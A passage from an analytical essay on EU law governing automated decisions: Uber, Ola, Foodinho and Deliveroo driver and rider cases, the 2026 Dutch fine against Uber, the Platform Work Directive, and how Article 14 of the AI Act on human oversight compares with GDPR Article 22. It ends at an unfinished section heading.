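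A low override rate is much stronger evidence when someone has independently measured the software's errors. If a careful second interview showed that 10 per cent of profiles were wrong, clerks who changed 0.58 per cent could have corrected at most about one in 17 of the mistakes, and would not be an effective safeguard whatever their formal powers. If the second interview found errors in only 0.6 per cent of profiles, the same override rate could mean that the clerks had caught nearly all of them.

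A high rate of changed results is useful evidence that reviewers have real authority, but it doesn't prove that they change the right ones. It also doesn't measure how many people the software wrongly passed over, because reviewers who see only the flagged cases can't find the others. And a high rate is a sign that the software is often wrong. If five in six matches are false, the reviewers may protect travellers from the police, but the unit has still examined many people's records for no good reason.

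Regulators could get better evidence from a random sample. The Dutch authority recommended that the tax administration compare its selected returns with randomly chosen ones, to see whether the software picks out some groups too often. It also wanted proof that profiling finds more violations than random checks alone. The tax administration could also use the sample to help test its officials. It could have some examine flagged and random returns without knowing which were which, then compare their conclusions with those of colleagues who had seen the flag.

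## Uber and the delivery platforms

People who drive or deliver through an app lose that income as soon as the company blocks their account. Often they receive only a short message, and only the company knows whether an employee reviewed their case first. Drivers in Amsterdam went to court to find out, and the Italian data protection authority inspected two delivery companies itself. A complaint in France led to the largest fine so far for solely automated decisions.

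### Drivers against Uber and Ola

In 2020, drivers from the United Kingdom and Portugal took Uber and the Indian ride-hailing company Ola to court in Amsterdam, where both had subsidiaries responsible for drivers' data. A British trade union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union, supported them, as did Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain data about themselves.

The District Court of Amsterdam ruled on three cases on 11 March 2021. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed because it suspected fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour, and that a specialised risk team then investigated and two employees had to agree before it closed an account. The court accepted this explanation and held that the closures were not solely automated, so they fell outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

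Uber's software had also temporarily blocked drivers' access without human involvement when it first detected signs of fraud. The court thought a temporary block did not affect drivers significantly enough for the rule on automated decisions to apply. But it ordered Uber to give two of the drivers the data behind their deactivation, because Uber had not made clear what they were accused of doing.

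The other two cases were about access to data. The court accepted that Uber matched drivers with passengers automatically, but saw no evidence that this affected drivers significantly. Ola lost on one important point. Its decisions to deduct money from drivers' earnings for rides classified as invalid were fully automated, and the court ordered the company to explain the main criteria behind them.

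The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a different conclusion on 4 April 2023. It found that the human review behind some of Uber's deactivations was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied and the drivers were entitled to an explanation.

Uber described essentially the same procedure on appeal. The result changed because the judges wanted evidence that employees had really assessed these particular drivers, and Uber produced too little. The risk team had decided from an office in Kraków, Poland, without letting the drivers answer the allegations. Uber also hadn't shown in enough detail who the reviewers were and what they had examined.

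Requiring two employees to agree does not guarantee a real review, because two people can approve an unexplained fraud alert almost as quickly as one. Contact with the driver is better evidence of one, because the driver can explain that a suspicious detour avoided a closed road, which the software may not have detected. The appeal court's demand for evidence was reasonable, since only Uber could show what had happened in Kraków.

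The Court of Appeal also took a broader view of which decisions significantly affect drivers. It required Uber to explain how it allocated rides and set fares, and Ola to explain how it used fraud scores and earnings profiles. The court rejected the companies' argument that trade secrecy justified withholding this information, almost two years before the Court of Justice dealt with trade secrets in the Austrian credit case.

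The drivers then had to go back to court to enforce the judgment. In October 2023 an Amsterdam judge found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties to two drivers, from Britain and Portugal, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). Few drivers could pursue a company this far without the support of a union or a similar group.

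### Foodinho and Deliveroo in Italy

Inspectors from the Italian data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (Garante), could demand documents and look at the software, so the authority did not have to rely on what a company chose to tell a court.

Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery company Glovo, gave each rider an "excellence" score, which determined who could book shifts first. The score depended on customer and restaurant ratings, how many orders the rider delivered and whether they worked at busy times. A rider who turned down orders could therefore get fewer or worse shifts. Another part of the system assigned orders based on factors such as the rider's location. The company could also block or deactivate accounts.

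On 10 June 2021, the Garante found that Foodinho had not properly explained the system to its riders and lacked both the safeguards in Article 22(3) and proper accuracy checks. It ordered the company to correct these failures and to prevent ratings from leading to discrimination.

The Garante decided a similar case against Deliveroo on 22 July 2021. It found that the company had not been transparent about how its software assigned orders and shifts. It also objected to the amount of data Deliveroo collected, which included each rider's location every 12 seconds.

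The Garante investigated Foodinho again after a rider died in a road accident while making a delivery in Florence in October 2022. After his death, the company sent him an automatic message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms. The Garante's second decision, of 13 November 2024, again found that riders could not properly obtain human intervention or contest automated decisions.

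| Decision | Riders | Fine | Main orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foodinho, June 2021 | About 19,000 | €2.6 million | Explain the system, check the data, let riders contest decisions, prevent discrimination through ratings |
| Deliveroo, July 2021 | About 8,000 | €2.5 million | Explain the system, limit data collection and storage, check the algorithms' results |
| Foodinho, November 2024 | More than 35,000 | €5 million | Rewrite deactivation messages, have trained staff review decisions, stop using facial recognition to identify riders |

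The second Foodinho fine was almost twice the first, but the company also had almost twice as many riders, so both fines came to roughly €140 per rider. The comparison is crude because the 2024 decision also punished the company for using facial recognition and for passing location data to other companies. Still, a fine that grows only as fast as the workforce gives a company little additional reason to change.

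A Milan court annulled the first fine as disproportionate, but in September 2023 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, overturned that judgment and sent the case back.

The Garante's orders covered thousands of riders, including those who had never complained. But the Garante found similar problems at Foodinho three years later, so a regulator evidently has to check whether a company has carried out its orders.

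### The French complaint against Uber

The Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights organisation, complained to CNIL in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers and added to the complaint in 2021. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint covered the information Uber gave drivers, its transfers of their data outside the EU, and automated decisions to disconnect them from the platform.

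CNIL could not decide the case alone because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main establishment leads the investigation, and the other authorities concerned can comment on its draft decision. CNIL therefore forwarded the complaint to the Dutch authority, which began investigating in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

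The Dutch authority split the complaint into three decisions.

| Date of decision | Fine | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2023 | €10 million | Poor information about data storage and transfers, and obstacles to drivers' access to their data |
| 22 July 2024 | €290 million | Transfers of drivers' data to the United States without sufficient safeguards |
| 17 August 2026 | €824,990,000 | Solely automated deactivations and poor information about them |

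These fines total €1,124,990,000. The authority dealt with the drivers' loss of access to their work last, six years after LDH complained and eight years after the earliest incidents.

### What the Dutch authority found in 2026

The authority published its third decision on 21 August. Uber's software monitored how people drove and how customers rated them. If it flagged possible fraud, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account. Behaviour treated as suspicious included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Drivers with low ratings also lost access temporarily, and those whose ratings stayed low lost it permanently.

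The authority found that nobody at Uber took part in these decisions and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. It therefore found that Uber had violated Articles 22 and 13 of the GDPR, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

The case covered incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the authority. Some press reports, including Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), give the period as 2020 to 2022.

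On these findings, the regulator had an easier case than the drivers in the Amsterdam litigation, because if no employee was involved, nobody has to judge the quality of a human review. The two cases also largely concerned different decisions. The Amsterdam drivers contested permanent account closures for fraud, where Uber could point to its risk team. Neither CNIL nor the European Data Protection Board lists such closures among the violations of 2026.

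The two cases overlap on temporary blocks for suspected fraud. The District Court considered them too minor in 2021, but the Dutch authority considered them significant because a blocked driver can't accept rides or earn money. Uber says its suspensions were usually brief, which could matter in court because a driver blocked for an hour on a quiet morning loses very little. The authority's view is easier to defend if many of the blocks lasted for days, since a driver blocked from Friday to Monday may lose much of a week's income.

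Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* adds that the authority believes human review must be effective and able to change the outcome. This would matter if Uber produced evidence that employees had handled some of the cases. The dispute would then be much like the one in the Court of Appeal, where Uber had to show what its reviewers did.

### How large the fine is

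Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion. The GDPR's 4 per cent ceiling therefore allowed a fine of up to about €1.78 billion:

- €44.5 billion × 0.04 = €1.78 billion
- €824.99 million ÷ €44.5 billion = 1.85 per cent of turnover
- €824.99 million ÷ €1.78 billion = 46 per cent of the maximum

The GDPR bases the maximum fine on turnover from the year before the fine, not from the years of the violation, so Uber's growth during the long investigation raised the maximum. PPC Land notes that the authority has not said how much of the fine is for the automated deactivations and how much is for the lack of information.

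The fine is the second largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that the Irish regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 for transferring Facebook users' data to the United States. It equals about 72 per cent of the total value of GDPR fines imposed across the European Economic Area in 2025. Fines of any size are rare in the Netherlands, where the regulator issued them in only 0.03 per cent of cases between 2018 and 2023.

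### Uber's defence

Uber disputes the finding that software permanently removed drivers with low ratings, and says it never automated permanent deactivations. It also considers the fine disproportionate, because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. It says it ended the practices years ago, and that employees now review cases and drivers can dispute suspensions.

The first argument could make a substantial difference because permanent removal is the harshest measure in the decision, and a driver who loses an account clearly suffers a significant effect. If Uber can show that an employee with real authority considered each removal, much of the remaining dispute will concern temporary suspensions, where its position is stronger. A description of the procedure wasn't enough in the Court of Appeal, so Uber will probably need case files showing what its employees looked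 at.

*Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that Uber said it "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone. The wording is the journalist's paraphrase, so although it sounds like an admission that Uber once did this, it is weak evidence against the denial that Reuters reported.

Dividing the fine by 126 drivers gives about €6.5 million each, which overstates the amount per driver because the count covers only one year of the period and one ground for deactivation. It leaves out every driver whom the software suspended for suspected fraud, probably a much larger group. Neither Uber nor the authority has published the total, so outsiders cannot calculate a fair figure per driver. The GDPR also ties the maximum fine to turnover so that large companies feel the penalty, although regulators must consider the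 number of people affected, among other factors.

Uber's last argument supports a lower fine to some extent, but it doesn't make the earlier decisions lawful. An Uber spokesperson told Nairametrics that in 2021 the company stopped using this process to block drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and that in 2022 it ended ratings-based deactivations. The authority agrees that the violations have stopped. If these dates are right, Uber changed its practices after the investigation began but at least four years before the fine, so the size of the fine can't have caused the change. The complaint, the investigation or the Amsterdam litigation may have prompted it, or Uber may have had business reasons.

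The drivers receive none of the €825 million. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers request their data, is preparing a class action for compensation, according to the Reuters report. Members of the class would have to prove what each suspension cost them, but the regulator's findings should make it easier to show that Uber acted unlawfully.

### Fines under appeal

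Uber has appealed, and in October 2026 the European Data Protection Board reported that there was no final judicial decision. The law firm Mills & Reeve said the same on 4 November, in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Uber is also still contesting the 2023 and 2024 fines, so none of the three fines from the French complaint is final.

Outsiders can't easily predict how the latest appeal will go. In late August, The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reported that neither side had published the full decision. The available accounts give the authority's conclusions but not the evidence behind them, such as internal procedures or records of individual deactivations.

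PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then, or about €2.8 billion, had been annulled or was under legal challenge. Adding Uber's new fine to both amounts raises the share to about 46 per cent.

This share counts euros rather than cases and combines fines that courts have annulled with fines that companies are still contesting, so it doesn't mean that regulators lose almost half their cases. A few very large fines dominate the total. Meta is appealing its €1.2 billion fine, and a Luxembourg court has sent a €746 million fine against Amazon back to the regulator. These two would account for about two-thirds of the €2.8 billion. A company facing a fine of that size has a strong reason to appeal, since even a small reduction would pay for its lawyers. Drivers and competitors may therefore wait years to learn how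 much of an announced fine the company will pay.

### The Platform Work Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2831 on platform work, which covers people working through platforms such as Uber and Glovo, addresses many of these disputes more directly. Its rules on automated management protect the self-employed as well as employees, so Uber can't avoid them by arguing that its drivers run their own businesses. Member states must write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. In August, IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) described that process as still under way.

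Articles 10 and 11 deal with human oversight and human review.

| Question in the earlier cases | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| Can software block or close an account? | A human being must decide to restrict, suspend or terminate an account (Article 10) |
| Are the reviewers able to disagree with the software? | The platform needs enough staff with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions (Article 10) |
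| Does anyone check how the system treats workers? | The platform must evaluate its effects at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part (Article 10) |
| Does the worker learn the reasons? | The platform must give written reasons for restricting or closing an account no later than the day this takes effect (Article 11) |
| Can the worker have the decision reviewed? | The platform must answer a request in writing within two weeks (Article 11) |
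| What happens if the decision violated the worker's rights? | The platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer compensation (Article 11) |

Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive is much stricter on deactivations than Article 22 of the GDPR. It has no exception for contracts or consent, and it covers temporary suspensions regardless of how seriously they affect the worker, so a driver would no longer need to show that losing access for a weekend was significant. The right to an explanation under Article 11 also covers decisions that software merely supported, so a platform can't avoid it by having an employee approve the result.

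Platforms can reasonably object that some suspensions are urgent. If a stranger has taken over a driver's account, passengers may be at risk until someone blocks it, and software can do that within seconds. Article 10 makes no exception for such cases, so a platform would have to keep trained staff available at all hours, which is easier for Uber than for a small delivery company. It might also try a less severe measure, such as asking the driver to confirm their identity before the next ride, but a court could well regard this as a restriction of the account too.

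Article 10 uses the same term as the AI Act, "human oversight", but places the duty on the platform that manages the workers, whether or not it developed the software. It also protects the people who carry out the oversight from being dismissed or disciplined for overriding automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such rule, although employees who have to justify every disagreement with the system to a manager are likely to start agreeing with it.

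The directive does not specify how much thought a person must give a decision before it counts as "taken" by a human being. An employee in Kraków could still approve a list of suspensions in a few minutes, and a driver would still have to persuade someone that this wasn't enough. But the driver would have written reasons to compare with the facts, and workers' representatives would receive the results of the regular evaluations. Data protection authorities will enforce these articles where they concern personal data, and can impose fines up to the GDPR's 4 per cent ceiling.

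## How Article 14 was drafted and what it requires

Article 14 of the AI Act draws on both data-protection law and product-safety law. The drafting papers mention the right against solely automated decisions more than once, but product-safety law accounts for more of the final wording.

### The ethics guidelines of 2019

Article 14 goes back to ethics guidelines by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission. According to the Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the group published a draft in December 2018 and delivered a revised version in March 2019, after a consultation and meetings with member states.

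The guidelines were not binding. They contained seven requirements, beginning with "human agency and oversight". PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* is part of a European project's guidance on data protection in research. It quotes the group's opening principle that AI systems should support "human autonomy and decision-making".

Under "human agency", the group described the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions as key to people's autonomy and referred to Article 22 of the GDPR. This is the clearest documented link between Article 22 and Article 14 of the AI Act.

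But the group dealt with "human oversight" under a separate heading, using different concepts. A human "in the loop" can intervene in every decision the system makes, though the group considered this impossible or undesirable in many cases. A human "on the loop" can intervene while the system is being designed and monitors it in operation. A human "in command" oversees the system's overall activity and decides when to use it. These terms didn't come from data-protection law. Baum and Laux (2026) note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the first two have an especially long history in the debate on autonomous weapons.

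The group also drew up a list of questions for developers, asking whether they had guarded against overreliance on the system and whether there was a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. Both points later appeared in Article 14.

### The four forms in the White Paper

In February 2020, the European Commission set out its plans for AI legislation in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. The paper gave four examples of what human oversight could mean, two of which closely resemble the GDPR's rules.

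| Form of oversight | The Commission's example | Nearest equivalent in the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| A person must approve the result before it takes effect | Refusal of social security benefits | Meaningful human involvement, which takes a decision outside Article 22(1) |
| The result takes effect at once, but a person can review it afterwards | Refusal of a credit card | Human intervention under Article 22(3) |
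| A person monitors the system and can switch it off | Stop button in a driverless car | None |
| Designers limit what the system can do | A driverless car that stops when visibility is poor | None |

The Commission also wanted affected people to be able to seek human review, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence (Part 2 of 4)*.

Article 14 mostly developed the third form of oversight, monitoring a system and switching it off. It requires prior approval only for some biometric systems, and it gives affected people no right to a review. Limits on what the system can do ended up in a recital. The legislators thus based the general duty on the kind of oversight suited to a driverless car, and largely left human review of decisions on benefit claims and credit card applications to the GDPR.

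### From the proposal to the final text

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to the proposal's explanatory memorandum, the requirements for high-risk systems were derived from the expert group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. The proposed Article 14 had the same five paragraphs as the final version.

In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who monitors the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion on the proposal. They wanted highly qualified human oversight to help protect the right under Article 22 of the GDPR against solely automated decisions. They also called for a ban on automated recognition of people in publicly accessible spaces, but the legislators banned only some of these uses.

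The Council agreed its position in December 2022 and the European Parliament in June 2023. Both mostly adjusted details of Article 14, but they also wanted duties for organisations using AI and an exemption for minor uses.

| Subject | Proposal of April 2021 | Final text | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the system | Overseers can "fully" understand it | They can "properly" understand its "relevant" capacities and limitations | Both institutions dropped "fully" |
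| Stopping the system | A stop button or similar procedure | The system must also halt "in a safe state" | Parliament |
| Biometric identification | Two people confirm each match | Two qualified people check separately, with exceptions for police and border authorities | Council (separate checks, exceptions); Parliament (qualifications) |
| Qualifications of overseers | Mentioned in a recital | Binding duty of the deployer | Both |
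| Minor uses of AI in a listed area | High-risk | Exempt, unless the system profiles people | Both wanted an exemption; the profiling rule came out of their final negotiations |

The final Act's recitals refer to the 2019 guidelines and state that people keep their GDPR rights concerning solely automated decisions (European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024)).

The GDPR's wording reappears most clearly in Article 26(10), on police searches for suspects in recorded images. The police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone "based solely on" the search system's output, a phrase that Article 14 does not use.

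### What product-safety law explains

Product law better explains the approach to risk in Article 14. The article's phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for example, is standard in EU machinery law. The 2006 Machinery Directive required manufacturers to design dangers out of a machine where possible, protect people from those that remained, and then warn users about the rest. Article 14(2) similarly gives human oversight a particular role where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

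The law firm Freshfields points out that, for AI in regulated products, the Act relies on the conformity assessments in existing product legislation, which follow a 2008 EU decision.

The 2026 amendments brought Article 14 even closer to product law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves its wording unchanged but allows the Commission to limit its application to certain products whose own safety rules provide equivalent protection. The Commission has no similar power to set aside Article 22 of the GDPR.

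The origin of the reference to automation bias is less certain. The expert group's question about overreliance is a more likely direct source than the Commission's 1992 memorandum on data protection, which had described the problem. Engineers and psychologists had also been studying it for decades, so the similarity to the memorandum doesn't prove that the drafters used it.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

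Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The design must include suitable "human-machine interface tools", such as a screen that shows the overseer what the system is doing. A yearly audit would not be enough if nobody could intervene between audits.

Under the second paragraph, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when the system is used as intended and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. A vendor may describe its ranking software as only an aid to recruiters, but it can probably foresee that busy employers will reject everyone below a certain rank. Arguably, it should design the oversight measures to account for this.

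Under the third paragraph, these measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which it is used. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A vendor could, for instance, program the software to hold back rejections for a day, or tell the employer to have someone check a sample of them. Some of the protection can therefore depend on the deployer following instructions.

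The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- **Understand and monitor the system.** An overseer should know, for example, that the software has trouble with scanned documents, and be able to notice when it suddenly gives all of them a score of zero.
- **Stay aware of automation bias.** The paragraph stresses this for systems that provide information or recommendations to human decision-makers.
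- **Interpret the output correctly.** A score of 70 could mean that an applicant has a 70 per cent chance of doing well in the job, or that they rank above 70 per cent of the other applicants. Someone who confuses the two may reject a good candidate in a strong field.
- **Disregard, override or reverse the output.** The overseer must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation.
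- **Intervene or stop the system.** It must come to a halt in a safe state. With recruitment software this could simply mean leaving the remaining rejections unsent, but software that helps control a city's gas supply can't just switch everything off.

Automation bias is the hardest of these to turn into a design requirement. A provider can add a warning, but an overseer may read it every morning and still accept every recommendation. The provision requires the provider to enable awareness of the bias but does not require it to prevent the bias.

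The fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the Act's recitals, one of them can be the person operating the system, and it may be enough for the system to record their separate checks automatically in its logs.

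Using two people does not guarantee a careful check, as the case of Uber's risk team showed. The word "separately" helps somewhat, because the second person can't simply endorse the first one's conclusion. But two people who look at the same blurred image can still make the same mistake.

The requirement for two separate checks does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception can remove the second check where a mistake would do the most harm. The rest of Article 14 still applies.

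### The people the deployer must assign

The provider will usually never meet the overseers Article 14 describes. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces this duty and the deployer's freedom to organise its own staff and resources when implementing the provider's oversight measures.

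The Act doesn't define "support". It could reasonably include enough time and access to the relevant files, because even a trained recruiter with full authority can't assess an application without them.

Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A regulator could use the logs to help establish whether an overseer opened an application before confirming its rejection, if the software records this.

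The duty to follow the provider's instructions may limit what the deployer does. Levitina cites Enqvist's concern that deployers might not develop oversight beyond those instructions, even if the provider's measures are inadequate. An employer with poor instructions could hardly claim that they prevented it from hiring a second recruiter, since Article 26(3) preserves its other legal duties. But Article 26(1) would give it little incentive to pay for checks that the provider hadn't asked for.

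Public bodies and certain private deployers, such as banks that assess creditworthiness, must describe their human oversight measures in a fundamental rights impact assessment. Levitina wants these assessments to include detailed job descriptions for overseers and regular checks of their performance. Her proposal would cover public employers but not ordinary private companies that buy recruitment software, because those companies don't have to carry out the assessment.

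The Digital Omnibus on AI weakened a related duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers of any AI system must now support the development of their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26(2) still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary competence.

### The exemption for minor influence

Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI, including the filtering of job applications and the evaluation of candidates. A system on the list is normally high-risk, but Article 6(3) exempts it if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out four situations in which the exemption can apply:

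- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as removing duplicate applications.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the language of a finished letter.
- It detects patterns in earlier human decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as translating applications before someone assesses them.

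The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Software that ranks applicants by how well they are likely to perform therefore remains high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final decision. A vendor cannot claim the exemption by calling the ranking a "preparatory task" for the recruiter. SCHUFA similarly described its score as preparation for the bank's decision.

Profiling matters more under the AI Act than under Article 22 of the GDPR, because an Annex III system that profiles people remains high-risk whatever humans do afterwards.

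Levitina considers the word "materially" subjective and fears that providers of systems that don't profile anyone could use it to avoid their duties. The provider makes the initial assessment itself and must document its reasons, register the system and show the documentation to the authorities if they ask.

The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on these rules by 2 February 2026. It released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation in May. According to Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the draft states that adding a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category if that person can't in practice overturn its output. If the final guidelines keep this position, a provider won't be able to get the exemption by adding an employee who merely signs off on the results.

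### Articles 22 and 14 compared

| | Article 22 of the GDPR | Article 14 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A high-risk AI system, even if it only assists a human decision |
| Duty-holder | The controller | The provider, with separate duties for the deployer in Article 26 |
| Moment | Before the decision takes effect or, for permitted automated decisions, afterwards | Design before the system goes on the market, oversight throughout its use |
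| Standard | Meaningful human involvement, or an exception with safeguards | People can effectively understand, monitor, override and stop the system, in proportion to its risks |
| Individual right | Not to be subject to the decision; human intervention, stating one's view and contesting where the contract or consent exception applies | None in Article 14; other articles provide for notice and an explanation |

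"Materially influencing" a decision is probably a much lower threshold than making it alone. A tool that affects the outcome but leaves a recruiter real discretion can therefore fall outside Article 22 and still have to meet Article 14. The difference matters because the people most exposed to automation bias are those who use a recommendation to make their own decision.

Neither rule displaces the other. The Digital Omnibus on AI reworded the data-protection clause in Article 2(7) of the AI Act, but the clause still leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from two provisions on specific uses of data.

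### An invented example: 2,000 applications in one day

Suppose that a private company receives 2,000 applications for a job. It has bought software that ranks applicants by their predicted performance, and it gives one recruiter a single eight-hour day to deal with them. Without any breaks, the recruiter has:

- 8 hours × 3,600 seconds = 28,800 seconds
- 28,800 seconds ÷ 2,000 applications = 14.4 seconds per application

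The company could organise this work in several ways. The ranking is profiling, so the software is high-risk in all of them.

The software rejects the 1,900 lowest-ranked applicants by email, and the recruiter interviews some of the others. The rejections are solely automated decisions with significant effects, so the company needs an exception under Article 22(2). It might argue that the number of applications made automation necessary. The Article 29 Working Party accepted that this could be true for tens of thousands of applications, but the argument is weaker for 2,000, which one recruiter could read in about 167 hours, or 21 working days, at five minutes each.

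If an exception based on a contract or consent did apply, rejected applicants could ask for human intervention. If 5 per cent of them did, the recruiter would have 95 cases to review. At five minutes each, that would take almost another working day.

The software could still comply with Article 14. If the recruiter notices that every scanned CV has scored zero and stops the rejection emails, dozens of applicants may be saved from a mistake, but the remaining rejections are still not human decisions.

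With one-click confirmation, the software proposes each rejection but sends it only after the recruiter clicks "confirm". The recruiter now takes part in every decision and may have full authority to disagree. But 14.4 seconds per application is hardly enough time to consider all the relevant data, which the Working Party expected the recruiter to do. The company would struggle to show that most rejections involved a meaningful human decision.

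The recruiter can properly decide some applications in a few seconds, such as when the job requires a medical licence and the applicant clearly states that they don't have one. If 1,500 applications were this simple and took five seconds each, the recruiter would have 21,300 seconds left for the other 500, or 42.6 seconds each. That is about three times the average, but still very little time for comparing people's careers.

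Under Article 14, the vendor's responsibility depends largely on the interface. A screen that shows only a rank and a confirmation button gives the recruiter little chance to interpret or question the result. If the screen also shows the CV, the main reasons for the rank and a warning about known weaknesses, the vendor may have done what the article requires. The recruiter's lack of time is then the company's responsibility, and could breach its duty under Article 26(2) to give them the necessary support.

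Under full review, the company allows 21 working days instead of one. The recruiter reads each application before looking at its rank, and then decides. These decisions fall outside Article 22(1). Article 14 still applies to the software, even though the recruiter barely uses the rank.

The company might try to save time by having the recruiter read only some of the applications. At five minutes each, the recruiter can read 96 in a day. If those are the 96 highest-ranked applications, nobody has assessed the other 1,904 applicants, and their rejections are still solely automated.

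Reading 96 randomly chosen applications would be a better way to find out whether the software makes systematic mistakes, because the sample would include people it had ranked low. This could be a sensible oversight measure under Article 14, but it wouldn't give the other 1,904 applicants a human decision.

### Whether someone must actually oversee the system

Article 14 requires that people "can" effectively oversee a system and are "enabled" to intervene. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, concludes that the article requires a human to be able to override the system but does not require one to be present.

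The drafting history supports this reading. Parliament's 2023 version dropped the word "can" and would have required designs that ensured systems "be effectively overseen". The final text returned to the Commission's wording, which also suits a rule addressed to vendors, since they can't make a customer's employee pay attention.

Baum and Laux take a more demanding view of "effectively overseen". They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to consciously monitor the system and, where needed, intervene to substantially reduce its risks. An untrained employee who has the password for the override function would not qualify.

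They base this on a distinction between two causal roles. A human is in the loop if the process can't produce a decision without them, and on the loop if the process runs by itself but they can correct it. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. In the invented example, the recruiter who has to click "confirm" is a gate. If the software sent the rejections at six o'clock unless the recruiter cancelled them, the recruiter would be a switch.

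Baum and Laux treat human oversight as a form of the second role. A recruiter who confirms every rejection without thinking is part of the process but doesn't oversee it, while someone who watches for unusual patterns and stops the software when necessary does, even without being involved in most of the decisions. They conclude that well-organised oversight under Article 14 may protect people better than the formal human presence that Article 22's wording seems to require.

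The case law makes this comparison less favourable to Article 14. The Working Party and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already rejected token involvement under Article 22, so the recruiter who clicks without thinking would probably fail under both rules. And someone who corrects only general patterns may never notice that the software has misread one applicant's CV.

Baum and Laux's classification also doesn't fit all of Article 14. The fifth paragraph prohibits any action on a biometric match until two people have confirmed it. This makes those two people gates, yet the legislators placed the rule under the heading "Human oversight". The legal term therefore covers more than the role Baum and Laux assign to it, though this doesn't refute their theory, because they don't claim to be interpreting the Act's own terms.

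The deployer's duties in Article 26 help reconcile the two readings. A company that bought well-designed software but assigned nobody to oversee it would break the Act, even if the vendor had complied with Article 14.

Neither article specifies how closely the overseer must watch. There is no set number of cases to check or minimum time for each, and a fixed number would hardly suit both recruitment software and a power grid. Bauer adds that an outsider can see whether a company assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person can catch mistakes.

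One person may also have to act as both gate and switch, especially in a small company. Baum and Laux warn that a person who helps run a process can lose the distance needed to criticise it. They suggest having someone else examine the overall pattern of decisions, or designing the software to show where the person's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. In the invented example, a manager outside the recruitment team could compare the rejections with a sample that another recruiter assessed without seeing the ranks.

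Experience with the software can also weaken an overseer's independence. Baum and Laux give the example of a doctor who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care and gradually adopts its way of recognising danger. A recruiter who has worked with the same rankings for years could come to judge candidates by the software's criteria. This recruiter might understand the system well and know how to override it, but rarely see a reason to.

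## Whether human reviewers correct the machine

Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act both rely on a person being able to tell when the software is wrong. In 2022 Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, surveyed policies that require human oversight and called this "an uninterrogated assumption", as Wilson, Swana and colleagues recount in *Humanwashing* (2026). Green found no empirical evidence that such policies improve decisions. He also argued that the policies let public bodies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm.

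### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

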